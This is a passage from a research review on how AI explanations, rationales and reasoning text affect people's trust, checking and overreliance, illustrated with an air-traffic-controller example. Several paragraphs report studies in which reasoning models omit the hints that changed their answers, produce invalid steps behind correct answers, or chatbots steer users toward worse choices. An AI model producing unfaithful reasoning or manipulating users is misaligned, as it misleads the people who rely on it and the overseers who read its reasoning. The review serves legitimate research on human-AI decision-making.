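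People can also score well while using the wrong one of two familiar ideas. In the same experiment, ranking posts by writing quality gave the same order as ranking them by lack of toxicity in 85% of pairs. Someone who thought the algorithm rewarded politeness, when it actually rewarded writing quality, would get about 25 or 26 of the 30 test questions right. In an earlier version of the study, people did better than the theory predicted on an algorithm that divided likes by views. The researchers found that many were relying on unrelated features that happened to give similar rankings. Accuracy fell when the researchers chose posts for which those features no longer matched the algorithm.

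The same method would work for a controller who believes the system avoids storms when it has learned to turn flights left. A single practice case with the storm on the left could reveal her mistake, because the system would advise a left turn toward the storm instead of a right turn away from it.

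## Why a clear explanation can leave people wrong about the AI

A clear sentence about the storm can make the controller think she understands the system without making her mental model any more accurate. If that happens, she has no reason to ask for a practice case with the storm on the left, which would correct her mistake.

### The feeling of understanding

The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil described the illusion of explanatory depth in 2002. Their participants rated, on a seven-point scale, how well they understood devices such as zips, flush toilets and cylinder locks. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of how some of the devices worked and rated their understanding again. Next, they answered a question that required real knowledge of the device, read an expert's explanation, and gave further ratings.

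People's ratings of their own understanding fell after they tried to write an explanation. The ratings rose again after they read an expert's explanation, so the drop was not just a general loss of confidence. People judged their knowledge of other things, such as film plots or how to bake cookies, more accurately.

Rozenblit and Keil suggested that people mistake seeing a device's parts for knowing how they work together. People also seldom have to explain a device from start to finish, so they rarely discover what they don't know. Both apply to a display of feature weights. The controller can see that the storm counts for +0.25 and the traffic above for +0.15, and nobody asks her to explain how the system arrived at those numbers.

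Michael Chromik and colleagues looked for the illusion among users of AI explanations in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (2021). They showed feature weights for individual decisions to 40 people in supervised sessions and 107 online workers, all without a technical background, and left them to work out how the system behaved in general. Participants rated their own understanding lower after the researchers examined that understanding. Weights for single cases make it easy to overestimate how well one understands the system, because an input's weight can change from case to case. The storm might count for +0.25 when it is 10 miles away and for nothing at 50 miles, but someone who has seen only nearby storms would expect +0.25 every time.

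In *Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence* (2021), Romain Cadario, Chiara Longoni and Carey Morewedge compared the illusion of understanding for human and machine decisions. People rated how well they understood how a doctor or an algorithm identifies skin cancer, explained the process, and rated their understanding again. Their ratings fell less for the algorithm than for the doctor. People tend to regard algorithms as black boxes, so they had overestimated their understanding of the algorithm less.

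Cadario and colleagues also found that a brief explanation of the algorithm made people feel they understood it better and made them more willing to use it. This is a benefit if the algorithm is accurate, but a brief explanation of a poor algorithm might have the same effect. Chromik's participants had studied many explanations before they rated themselves, so their illusion of understanding may have come partly from the explanations. The experiments differ in too many ways to show whether it did.

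False confidence can also make people reject good advice. MIT Sloan describes a study by Kellogg, DeStefano and colleagues in which staff at a large fashion company accepted advice less often from an algorithm whose workings they could see than from one they couldn't interpret. The researchers suggest that people who can see how an algorithm works may believe they understand it. People who believe this will find it easier to overrule the algorithm, whether or not they have found a real fault.

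### Reasons with nothing in them

Some explanations persuade people without containing any information. In 1978 Ellen Langer and colleagues reported an experiment in which a stranger asked to go ahead of people who were about to use a photocopier. The table shows how many agreed.

| Reason the stranger gave | To copy 5 pages | To copy 20 pages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 24% |
| "Because I have to make copies" | 93% | 24% |
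| "Because I'm in a rush" | 94% | 42% |

The reason in the middle row, having to make copies, is empty because it applies to everyone at a photocopier. Researchers call such reasons placebic, after the placebo. The empty reason worked as well as a real one when the favour was small, but no better than giving no reason when the favour was larger.

Malin Eiband and colleagues (2019) gave placebic explanations to users of a nutrition advice system and found that they trusted the system about as much as with real explanations. For the controller, a placebic explanation would be "the system advises a left turn because it has analysed the traffic data". The study was small and the advice was low-stakes, so the situation was more like the request to copy 5 pages than the request to copy 20.

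Even irrelevant citations can make people trust an AI's answers more. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which Yifan Ding and colleagues added citations to a chatbot's answers. People trusted the answers more when they had citations, even randomly chosen ones. People who checked the citations trusted the answers less.

Longer explanations have an effect similar to that of the counterfactual sentences in the blood-alcohol experiments. Mark Steyvers and colleagues (2025) showed people language models' answers to multiple-choice questions, along with the models' explanations, and asked them to estimate how likely each answer was to be right. People overestimated the models' accuracy. Longer explanations made them more confident in the answers but did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones.

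### Following good and bad advice alike

Explanations that make people trust an AI more help when the AI is right, but they do harm to the extent that people also accept wrong advice more often. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022), this effect varied with the kind of explanation. Participants followed wrong recommendations 62.0% of the time without an explanation, 62.5% with feature-based explanations, and 70.9% when the explanation was a prediction of the outcome.

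*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) tested explanations written by GPT-4o. The 320 participants judged whether people earned more than a certain income or whether students had passed a course. A quarter saw only the model's prediction, and the rest also saw an explanation in neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive language. The explanations appeared word by word, as in a chatbot, to discourage people from skipping them.

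None of the explanations reliably changed how often people were right. People followed the model's prediction more often with a neutral explanation than with none. The persuasive version had a similar but less certain effect, and the extreme version had a smaller one, perhaps because people found it unconvincing. Marusich and colleagues also found that explanations increased acceptance of wrong predictions at least as much as acceptance of right ones.

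An invented example shows how this can leave accuracy unchanged. Suppose the AI is right in 70 of 100 cases and each case has only two possible answers, so anyone who rejects wrong advice chooses the right answer.

| | Without an explanation | With an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 56 of 70 | 59 of 70 |
| Wrong advice accepted | 15 of 30 | 18 of 30 |
| Total agreement with the AI | 71% | 77% |
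| Correct decisions | 56 + 15 = 71% | 59 + 12 = 71% |

The explanation gains three correct decisions and loses three. An employer who measured only agreement would conclude that the explanation had worked.

Marusich and colleagues had not planned to split the results this way, so the finding needs to be replicated. They also found that people took longer to decide after reading the extremely persuasive explanations, even though timing began only once the full text was on the screen. About 30% of participants given no explanation or a neutral one were more accurate than the AI, compared with about 23% of those given either persuasive version, but this difference could be due to chance. Unlike most people who use AI advice, participants learned after every decision whether they had been right.

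### The 228 evaluators

Results from online tasks may not apply to people judging real proposals. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment with 228 evaluators at MIT Solve, which funds projects with a social purpose. The evaluators made 3,002 decisions about whether 48 proposals for improving access to healthcare should go forward. They made some decisions alone and others after seeing a recommendation from GPT-4 to pass or fail the proposal, either by itself or with a written rationale.

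GPT-4 produced the rationales the same way it produced its recommendations, by generating plausible text, so they were not records of how it had reached those recommendations. Evaluators with AI help were 19% more likely to make the decision the AI recommended, especially when it recommended rejection. Adding rationales made evaluators follow the recommendations more often but did not lead to better decisions than the recommendations alone.

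*The Narrative AI Advantage?* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, found that the effect of rationales depended on the AI's reason for recommending that a proposal fail. When the reason was a matter of judgement, evaluators followed the AI 12 percentage points more often if they had read a rationale. When it was a matter of fact, they followed the AI about equally often with and without one. People can check a factual objection against the proposal, but a claim that an idea isn't original enough is harder to check. The effect was the same for experts and non-experts, although "expert" here meant someone with a connection to MIT Solve, such as a staff member or regular reviewer.

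The researchers also recorded evaluators' mouse clicks. When the AI recommended failing a proposal on factual grounds, evaluators who clicked more were more likely to overrule it, particularly if they were shown a written rationale. A rationale may therefore help people who are already examining the case by giving them something specific to test. But the clicks don't show whether evaluators examined the case before deciding to disagree or decided first and then looked for support.

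*AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) reports on a newer version in which bare recommendations improved decisions but recommendations with rationales did not. There, rationales led evaluators to reject more proposals that an independent panel of experts would have advanced. In the 2025 conference version, evaluators did better with either kind of AI help than alone. The two versions conflict on whether advice with a rationale is better than no advice, but in both, rationales made evaluators follow the AI more often without improving their decisions.

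### What readers of reasoning text get wrong

It is easy to distrust a rationale that a model writes to justify its answer. Reasoning text seems more trustworthy because the model produces it before the answer, and producing it often makes the answer more accurate. Readers may assume that the text shows the model's calculation as it happens. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, 2025) tested whether people can tell which earlier sentences in a reasoning text influenced a later one.

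To find the true influences, the researchers chose a target sentence from the text, deleted one earlier sentence, left everything else in place, and had the model write the target again. They turned off the randomness in the model's word choice, so only the deletion could change the result. If the new sentence had a different meaning, the model had depended on the deleted one. Another language model rated how similar the two versions were on a scale from 0 to 10. The researchers counted a score of 2 or less as a change and 8 or more as no change, and left out anything in between. They never deleted the sentence immediately before the target, because the model would have written that sentence again.

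In one question, the model is working out how far James runs in a week if he does three 60-metre sprints on three occasions. The target sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." Participants choose from four earlier sentences:

- a remark that James is doing sprints
- a restatement of the numbers in the problem
- "Hmm, let me break this down step by step."
- a remark about first understanding the components

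The correct answer is the "Hmm" sentence. Without it, the model started planning what to find instead of stating the length of a sprint. The restatement looks like the obvious choice because it contains the 60 metres, but the model could presumably still read that distance in the problem if the restatement were missing.

Eighty people with university degrees answered 50 such questions, based on 30 texts from the models DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3. Each question had one correct choice and showed how the target would change without it. Participants could earn a bonus for a high score, but they averaged only 29%, compared with 25% for guessing. Neither further education nor experience with AI helped. Even when at least half of participants agreed on an answer, it was right only about 40% of the time. Readers often shared the same wrong account of what the model was doing, so their errors were not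 just random.

The test is demanding, and it covers only what influences individual sentences. Deleting the "Hmm" changes the model's next sentence but probably not its final answer of 540 metres, so someone who chose the restatement may still understand why 540 is correct. Deleting sentences one at a time can also miss an influence. If two sentences contain the same fact and the model needs it, deleting either one alone changes nothing. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that people can't see what influences each sentence, but weaker evidence that they misunderstand why the model reached its answer.

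### Unfaithful text and misread text

Reasoning text can mislead people in two ways. If the text is unfaithful, even someone who reads it correctly will get a false picture of the model. Readers can also misread a faithful text by drawing conclusions about the model that the text does not support.

Researchers don't need human readers to test whether a model's reasoning text reflects how it reached its answer. In *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, added hints about the answer to questions. When a hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether its reasoning text mentioned the hint. On average, it did in 25% of cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. In the other cases, even a careful reader couldn't have learned from the text that the hint had influenced the answer.

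Text can also contain faulty steps that lead to a correct answer. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026), Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues trained small language models on artificial arithmetic problems for which a computer can check every step. On the hardest problems, which were longer than any the models had trained on, 31.6% of correct answers had invalid steps. More than half of these faulty texts had the right form and correct arithmetic but used the wrong quantities.

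In one of the problems, a salt marsh has 21 manatees, and each manatee has 21 salivary glands. A step that should add the number of glands to another number could add the number of manatees instead and still get the right total, so a reader who checked only the sums would miss the mistake.

Puduppully and colleagues also trained models on reasoning texts that belonged to other problems. These models still answered about 82% of familiar problems correctly, mostly the short ones, even though they wrote steps about quantities that weren't in the problem. The researchers note that their experiments don't measure faithfulness, since a model could calculate correctly internally while writing faulty text. Their models were also tiny by current standards. But the results show that readers can't infer from a correct answer that the reasoning written with it is valid.

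Unfaithful and misread explanations need different remedies. A better display or some training might help people who misread an explanation, but would only make an unfaithful one more convincing. Levy and colleagues' result falls between the two cases. Their participants misjudged what influenced the model, but they read the sentences in the ordinary way, and an explanation is not faithful for an ordinary reader if its ordinary meaning hides what the model depended on.

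### Summaries and diagrams

Companies often show users a summary of the reasoning text instead of the text itself. *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2025) compared four versions of the reasoning behind answers to questions about dates and events: DeepSeek-R1's raw text, a summary of it, an explanation written afterwards, and steps that a program built from the relevant facts. Each of 100 people saw five examples of one version and rated them on a five-point scale.

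| Version | "I understood the reasoning" | "There were no major gaps" | Mental demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw reasoning text | 3.46 | 3.33 | 4.65 |
| Summary | 4.55 | 4.54 | 2.87 |
| Explanation written afterwards | 4.27 | 4.26 | 2.92 |
| Steps built by a program | 4.56 | 4.72 | 2.31 |

People found the raw text the hardest to follow. More surprisingly, they thought the summaries had fewer gaps, even though the researchers had asked for summaries of under 100 words, which must have left out most of the original. Gaps are easier to notice in a long text with hesitations and changes of direction than in a short, orderly one.

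The summaries and explanations also came from a different model, GPT-4o-mini, than the one that produced the answers, so they were a step further from the calculation than the text people disliked. Bhambri and colleagues collected only ratings, so the study shows which version felt clear but not which one people understood.

When Bhambri and colleagues used the same four versions to train other language models, the raw text produced the most accurate models in three cases out of four, and the steps built by a program did poorly. The text most useful to a model may therefore be the hardest for a person to read. They conclude that developers should let models write whatever helps them answer, and produce explanations for users separately. This would make explanations easier to read, but someone would still have to check that they are faithful.

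Other researchers have tried to make the full text easier to inspect. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), by Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, begins with a survey of nine experienced users who looked for errors in a sample text. They complained that it was long and repetitive, and several could not trace conclusions back to their premises because the model kept correcting itself and changing direction. Some looked for errors in the opening plan, some in key assumptions, and some in passages where the model repeated itself.

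The researchers then built ReasonDiag, which splits a reasoning text into sentences and uses a language model to link each claim to the earlier claims that support it. It checks factual claims by searching the web and translates logical steps into formulas that a program can test. A diagram shows which steps look wrong and which later steps depend on them. In interviews, 16 people said ReasonDiag helped them find errors and their causes.

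ReasonDiag addresses errors in the text rather than faithfulness. It uses a language model, which reads the text much as a person would, to link claims that appear to support one another. Levy and colleagues found their links by deleting sentences, so the two methods could give quite different diagrams. In the problem about James, ReasonDiag would probably link the length of a sprint to the restatement of the numbers and ignore the "Hmm".

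Diagrams don't always improve people's judgement either. In *Graphionale* (2026), Wang, Ma and colleagues had the language model GPT-5.4 arrange its reasons as a map of claims, linked by lines showing support or objection. They derived a written version from the same map, so the two versions differed only in form. They tested 204 people on questions that required either verbal or visual reasoning. They mainly measured trust calibration, which is how well people's trust matches whether the AI is right.

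The diagrams improved calibration on verbal questions, especially hard ones, but people found them more tiring and less satisfying than text. On visual questions, the diagrams made calibration worse, but people found them more engaging and helpful. In both cases, a company that chose its display by asking users what they liked would have picked the format that led to worse calibration.

### Deference to visible reasoning

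Lack and colleagues argue in their November 2026 paper that developers should stop presenting reasoning text to users as an explanation. Phrases such as "upon reconsidering the evidence" make a system sound as though it is thinking. People can then treat it as something that could judge on their behalf. Whether they defer to it depends on whether they also believe its judgement is better than theirs. Decades of comparisons between computers and human experts have encouraged that belief.

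Lack and colleagues give the example of an earlier medical study in which some participants saw an explanation that contradicted known medical facts and reasoned that "the model must know something I don't". Lack and colleagues add that faithful explanations wouldn't solve the problem, because an explanation can accurately describe how a system reached a wrong answer, and the user may still accept that answer.

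The paper contains no experiment, and it claims only that reasoning text provides the cues that make deference possible, not that it necessarily increases deference. The MIT Solve experiment supports this concern, but its evaluators read short rationales. Long reasoning texts full of doubts and corrections might make people more cautious. Hiding the text would also deprive readers of a way to catch errors. Eight of the nine users in the ReasonDiag survey said they reviewed reasoning text sometimes or often, and a reader who spots a false premise can reject the answer without knowing whether the text is faithful. To find out whether visible reasoning text increases deference, researchers would need to give people the same right and wrong answers with the text visible or hidden, and count how many of each they accept.

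### Remedies that researchers have tested

One option is to replace the explanation with the model's own estimate of how likely it is to be right. Ruth Cohen, Sarit Kraus and colleagues compared such estimates with fluent explanations. According to SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026), people recovered from 16.2% of the AI's errors when they read explanations and 37.5% when they saw the estimate. But the differences between the four kinds of help in the study narrowly missed statistical significance, and in August 2026 the researchers revised their paper to conclude that no single kind works for every task. An estimate is also useful only if the model's confidence tracks its accuracy.

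Explanations can also express the model's confidence in words. Steyvers and colleagues changed the wording that had misled people, so that explanations sounded unsure when the model's internal confidence was low. People then estimated the model's accuracy more realistically and got better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

Warnings can change what people do without improving their understanding. *AI Watchdog* (2026) tested several protections against chatbots that steer users towards poor choices. People without protection followed the chatbot's recommendations 71.7% of the time, compared with 53.7% for those who got feedback as the chatbot tried to steer them. Half of the unprotected group chose a hotel that was more expensive and lower rated, compared with 13% of those who got the feedback. Yet none of the protections made people better at flagging the manipulation. A version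 of the feedback that also made people stop and think before continuing did not reliably reduce compliance.

Rozenblit and Keil found that people rate their understanding of something lower if they first have to explain it, but it is less clear that this changes their behaviour. In 2013 Philip Fernbach and colleagues reported that people who had to explain how a political policy would work became less sure that they understood it and took more moderate positions. When Jarret Crawford and John Ruscio repeated the experiments in 2021, people again said they understood less, but their positions stayed the same. A controller who has just failed to explain the system might likewise lower her rating but keep following its advice.

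Asking people to explain a system also reveals gaps in their understanding more readily than errors. A controller who wrongly believes that the system avoids storms can still explain it completely and fluently, so she may finish as confident as she began. Asking her to predict the system's advice would test her belief, as long as one of the cases has the storm on the left.

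## When people check an explanation and what time pressure changes

The controller can learn from a practice case that the system doesn't account for storms, but not whether its next piece of advice is right. Each time the system recommends a turn, she has to choose between checking the advice and accepting it. Checking takes time she could spend on other flights, so it isn't always the better choice.

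### Weighing a check against its cost

Checking is worthwhile if

p × d × L > c

Here p is the chance that the advice is wrong, d is the chance that a check will reveal the error, L is the loss that finding the error prevents, and c is the time and effort the check takes.

Suppose the system is wrong 10% of the time, and a 20-second look at the radar and weather would reveal half of its errors. A wrong turn would not be dangerous, but it would add ten minutes (600 seconds) of work later in her shift. On average, a check saves her 0.10 × 0.50 × 600 = 30 seconds, which is more than the 20 it takes, so she should make it. Now suppose traffic builds up, and each second she spends now is worth two seconds later. The same check then counts as 40 seconds, which is more than the 30 it saves, so she should accept the advice without checking.

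A better explanation can reverse the choice again. If the display drew the flights' predicted paths, a 5-second glance might reveal 90% of errors.

| Situation | Expected saving | Cost of checking | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet, 20-second check | 30 seconds | 20 seconds | Check |
| Busy, 20-second check | 30 seconds | 40 seconds | Accept |
| Busy, 5-second check of drawn paths | 54 seconds | 10 seconds | Check |

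If a wrong turn could cause a collision, L would be so large that she should check no matter how busy she was, as long as the check had a real chance of finding the error in time.

The formula leaves out false alarms. In the experiment by Chen, Liao and colleagues, some people rejected good advice because a weight looked slightly too high. If the controller's 20-second check also led her to reject 5% of the right advice, and she lost 600 seconds each time, she would lose another 0.90 × 0.05 × 600 = 27 seconds on average. The check would then save only 3 seconds, less than the 20 it takes, so she should skip it even on a quiet shift.

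### The maze experiments

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) propose that people weigh trade-offs like these, though not necessarily consciously. On this view, overreliance is often a choice rather than an unavoidable flaw in human thinking. They tested the idea on 731 online workers, who had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, about as often as people working alone in pilot tests.

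The main explanation was a highlighted path from the start to the suggested exit. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall, so anyone who followed it could see the mistake.

| Study | Participants | What the researchers varied | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 340 | Size of the maze, and whether people saw the path | The path reduced overreliance only in the largest mazes |
| 2 | 340, half of them from Study 1 | Highlighted path or written directions ("left, up, right") | People overrelied more with written directions |
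| 3 | 286, mostly from Studies 1 and 2 | How obvious the error was | Nobody overrelied when the path turned blue after crossing a wall |
| 4 | 114 | A bonus of 1 cent or 50 cents for each correct answer | People overrelied less for the larger bonus |
| 5 | 76 | The pay people would give up to see an explanation | People gave up more for highlighted paths, and more in harder mazes |

In a small maze, following the highlighted path is about as hard as finding the exit unaided, but in a maze 50 squares wide it is much easier. The researchers had also expected the path to help in medium-sized mazes, but it made no reliable difference there. Written directions were no better than having no explanation, presumably because they were so hard to trace through the maze.

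This could explain why explanations failed to reduce overreliance in many earlier experiments. For example, if people have to answer questions about a passage, reading the AI's explanation can take as much effort as reading the passage.

However, the mazes were unusually favourable to explanations, because a complete path proves that an exit is correct in a way that a list of feature weights can't prove that a flight should turn left. The result with the blue path also comes from only 15 people. A program that can detect when a path crosses a wall could reject that exit itself, but real systems can seldom detect which of their own steps is wrong.

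### Whether an answer can be verified

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that explaining an AI's reasoning helps people make decisions only to the extent that it lets them verify the AI's answer. They add that most tasks don't allow easy verification, whatever the explanation. For example, no explanation lets a bank clerk verify today that an applicant will repay a loan over five years. The controller, by contrast, can see on her own screen whether there is a storm to the right, though she can't verify a forecast of where it will be in 20 minutes.

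The word "only" may be too strong. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, people caught more of the AI's errors when they saw that it had misjudged similar past cases. Seeing those mistakes gave people a reason to think the AI was more likely than usual to be wrong, although it didn't verify the answer to the new case. In the formula, an explanation can therefore help by improving someone's estimate of p, as well as by raising d or lowering c.

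More detail can also make checking harder. *Beyond the Black Box*, a paper in *Management Science*, presents a mathematical model of a person with limited attention who gets imperfect advice from a machine. In the model, explanations change her belief about how good the machine is. A little explanation saves her effort without changing her accuracy or how much she relies on the advice. A more detailed explanation makes her more accurate overall by reducing overreliance, but also makes her reject more good advice.

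A detailed explanation can increase a user's mental effort and the time she takes when she is rushed, the task is complex and she doubts the machine, which is when she most needs help. Her doubt gives her a reason to work through all the detail, most of which she could ignore if she trusted the machine. This is a prediction from a theory, so designers would have to test a real display on users to find the right amount of detail.

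### Reading the explanation instead of checking

An explanation can take attention away from the evidence people need to check an AI's suggestion. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues, 2026), 16 hospital staff wore eye-tracking glasses while they considered an AI's suggestions for changing a shift plan. Twelve were ward managers or their assistants, and four were nurses. Each participant saw six suggestions with short explanations, such as "reduction of overstaffing", and six without.

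| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Share of viewing time on the advice and any explanations | 18.7% | 23.8% |
| Share of viewing time on the shift plan | 73.2% | 65.3% |
| Suggestions accepted, out of six | 4.44 | 4.50 |

Rollwagen and colleagues conclude that the explanations replaced some of the checking and mainly served as reassurance. This is plausible, but the eye movements could have other causes. Any added text will attract some attention, and a planner who reads that a shift is overstaffed may need less time to find the problem in the plan. Participants did not reliably spend fewer seconds on the plan. The researchers also didn't measure whether participants accepted the right suggestions, so the study can't show whether the change in attention did any harm.

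In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026) looked at why people might check less when they see an explanation. They asked 200 people to judge whether each of 12 cars was worth more than $15,000. The AI's advice was right only half the time, and about half of the participants saw feature weights with it. On average, participants gave up one correct judgement to follow wrong advice and corrected 0.6 wrong judgements by following correct advice.

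Participants then rated the AI's transparency, competence and responsibility for the outcome. The researchers used a statistical model to separate three routes by which perceived transparency might affect how many correct judgements people abandoned. A positive number for a route means people abandoned more of them.

| Route | Calculation | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | | −0.255 |
| Through trust in the AI's competence | 0.796 × 0.265 | +0.211 |
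| Through holding the AI responsible | 0.664 × 0.327 | +0.217 |
| Total | | +0.173 |

Seeing the AI as transparent seems to have helped people resist wrong advice, but it was also associated with more trust and a weaker sense of personal responsibility, which together outweighed the benefit. Both the trust and the weaker sense of responsibility fit the cost-benefit account. If trust leads the controller to estimate the chance of an error at 5% instead of 10%, she will expect a 20-second check to save her only 15 seconds, and she will skip it. She will also skip it if she feels that half the blame for a wrong turn would fall on the system.

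The evidence for these routes is weaker than it looks from the calculations, because the researchers randomly assigned only the explanations. The rest of each route is a correlation between ratings and behaviour. People gave the ratings after the task, so those who had followed the AI may have called it competent to justify what they had done.

People may sometimes overrely on AI advice without choosing to, because of anchoring, the tendency for the first answer they see to pull their own judgement towards it, even if they know it may be wrong. People can adjust away from an anchor with effort, but they tend to stop too early, especially when rushed. For this reason, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, expected deadlines to increase overreliance on advice that people see before making up their own minds.

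### What a deadline does

Swaroop and colleagues tested this with puzzles based on Lage and colleagues' aliens. Participants used a set of rules to choose a medicine for each alien, scoring 1 for the best medicine, 0.5 for an acceptable one and 0 for a wrong one. The AI's recommendations averaged 0.70. Its explanation gave a symptom that led to the recommended medicine, which participants could easily check against the rules.

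In an experiment with 316 people, participants solved puzzles in which they chose a medicine for an alien, usually with advice from an AI. Some saw the advice before deciding, while others decided first and could then change their answer. For a third group, each puzzle was randomly assigned one of these two arrangements or came without advice. Some participants worked for 20 minutes with a timer that counted down from 60 seconds for each alien, although they could take longer. Overreliance here means choosing the medicine the AI recommended when it was not the best one.

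| | Score, no timer | Seconds, no timer | Overreliance, no timer | Score, timer | Seconds, timer | Overreliance, timer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 0.66 | 86 | | 0.51 | 44 | |
| Advice first | 0.77 | 76 | 41% | 0.74 | 41 | 59% |
| Own decision first | 0.79 | 79 | 36% | 0.76 | 55 | 44% |
| Mixture | 0.73 | 76 | 50% | 0.73 | 54 | 44% |

The timer made everyone faster, and it clearly increased overreliance among people who saw the advice first. Their scores hardly changed, perhaps because they also accepted more of the good advice. People who got no advice scored much lower with the timer than without it, so the AI helped most when time was short.

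An earlier experiment with 159 people gave less clear results. Each person did two five-minute blocks with a timer and two without. When people saw the advice first, overreliance rose from 51% to 56% with the timer, a difference that could be due to chance. People also kept up their faster pace after the timer was gone, which made the two conditions harder to compare. If this also happens at work, a controller who has just had a busy hour may keep accepting advice quickly even once she has time to check it.

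Experts also relied on advice more when they were rushed. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology professionals to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. Two weeks later the same people judged the same images with an AI's estimates beside them. For half of the images, they had a 10-second countdown. The researchers calculated reliance as

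R = |F − I| / (|F − A| + |F − I|)

I is the expert's initial estimate, A is the AI's estimate and F is the expert's final one. If an expert first said 20%, the AI said 40% and the expert then said 30%, R would be 10 / (10 + 10) = 0.5. Average reliance was 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it. The measure ignores the direction of the change, so an expert who moved from 20% to 10%, away from the AI's 40%, would still score 0.25.

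Wrong advice overturned a correct judgement in 19 of 280 cases (about 7%) both with and without the countdown. (A judgement counted as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, a threshold for one kind of DNA test.) In these cases, the final estimates were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points with the countdown and 19.4 without it, but this difference is uncertain because each group had only 19 cases. Despite the extra reliance, the AI improved the experts' estimates overall.

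*When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024) reports similar figures for reliance, 0.49 and 0.55, but they apparently come from the same 560 assessments, so they are not independent support. Although the experts relied more on the AI with the countdown, their confidence was almost identical with and without it (3.63 and 3.65 out of 5).

### Fines, bonuses and a 30-second limit

The cost-benefit account implies that people will check more carefully when a mistake would have worse consequences for them. Haduong and Smith (2024) tested this in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* with 302 people who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Participants decided first, then saw the AI's advice and could change their answer. The AI was wrong about half of the reviews. Some people also saw highlighted words, and others saw an explanation written by ChatGPT,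 which could have written an equally fluent explanation for the opposite verdict.

Participants earned a 50-cent bonus for each correct answer. In one part of the experiment they also lost 80 cents for each wrong answer, and in another they had to answer within 30 seconds to earn the bonus. When they could lose money, people spent 40% longer on their first decision and 10% longer considering the advice, but their accuracy hardly changed.

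This seems to conflict with the maze study, in which a larger bonus reduced overreliance. The results probably differ because people can find the error in a maze if they look for it. With these reviews, people working alone are right only about 55% of the time, so they learn little by looking longer. In the formula, the fine increased L, but d was still close to zero.

The time limit did more harm. People had 30 seconds but used an average of 20, and their accuracy fell slightly. Those who saw ChatGPT's explanations became worse at using good advice to correct their mistakes and at keeping correct answers when the advice was wrong. Without time pressure, the same explanations had improved both. One participant said of the timed reviews, "I ended up relying on the AI's decision and just went with it."

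The effect of a deadline also depends on when it falls. Swaroop and colleagues describe research by Cao and colleagues in which people always made an initial decision before they saw the AI's advice. Giving them less time to study the case at the start did not consistently make them rely on the AI more, but giving them less time to reconsider after the advice appeared usually made them rely on it less.

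These studies suggest that rushed people tend to keep the answer they already have, which is the AI's if the advice came first and their own if they decided first. This would help explain why, as Rosbach and colleagues note, earlier research found that time pressure increased reliance in some cases and reduced it in others. But it doesn't explain why people in the hotel experiment abandoned more of their own correct answers under the time limit.

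### Making people decide first

Cognitive forcing means designing a task so that people must think before they can accept advice. Common methods are making people decide before they see the advice, making them wait for it, and showing it only when they ask. Vasconcelos and colleagues see cognitive forcing as increasing the effort of accepting the AI's answer unchecked, and a good explanation as reducing the effort of checking it.

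In a 2021 experiment by Zana Buçinca and colleagues, cognitive forcing reduced overreliance but also made people accept less of the good advice. Participants did best with the designs they liked and trusted least.

The extra time people took when they decided before seeing the advice varied widely in Swaroop and colleagues' experiments. In the 159-person experiment, deciding first took 17 seconds longer than seeing the advice first, with or without the timer. In the 316-person experiment, it added 14 seconds with the timer and 3 seconds without it, though the 3-second difference could be due to chance. Among people who got a mixture of arrangements, it added 23 seconds with the timer and 35 without it.

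Asking people to decide before they see the AI's advice may help only some of them. Swaroop and colleagues found that people who overrelied on the AI in the first half of a session tended to do so in the second half too. Among the half of participants who overrelied most, deciding first raised accuracy on hard puzzles under time pressure from 55% to 70%. The others were about as accurate either way, and on hard puzzles they were faster when they saw the advice first. A system could therefore show advice immediately by default, and ask for a decision first only when someone who tends to overrely faces a hard case. The researchers found the difference between the two groups by exploring their data afterwards, and they have not tested such a system.

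Deciding first also does not always prevent overreliance. Everyone in the hotel experiment decided first, and people still gave up correct answers, especially when short of time.

### When quick acceptance is the better policy

A slower method has to improve decisions enough to make up for the cases people don't reach. With the timer, people who saw the advice first took 41 seconds per alien and scored 0.74. At that rate, they would treat about 29 aliens in 20 minutes and earn 21.7 points. People who decided first took 55 seconds and scored 0.76, so they would treat about 22 aliens and earn 16.6 points. Showing the advice first is better if the aim is to treat as many aliens as possible.

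The faster group would also make more mistakes, losing 7.6 points to imperfect treatment compared with 5.2. If untreated aliens come to no harm but lost points do harm, deciding first becomes the better method once the harm from each lost point is worth slightly more than two points. This figure is rough because the difference between 0.74 and 0.76 could be due to chance.

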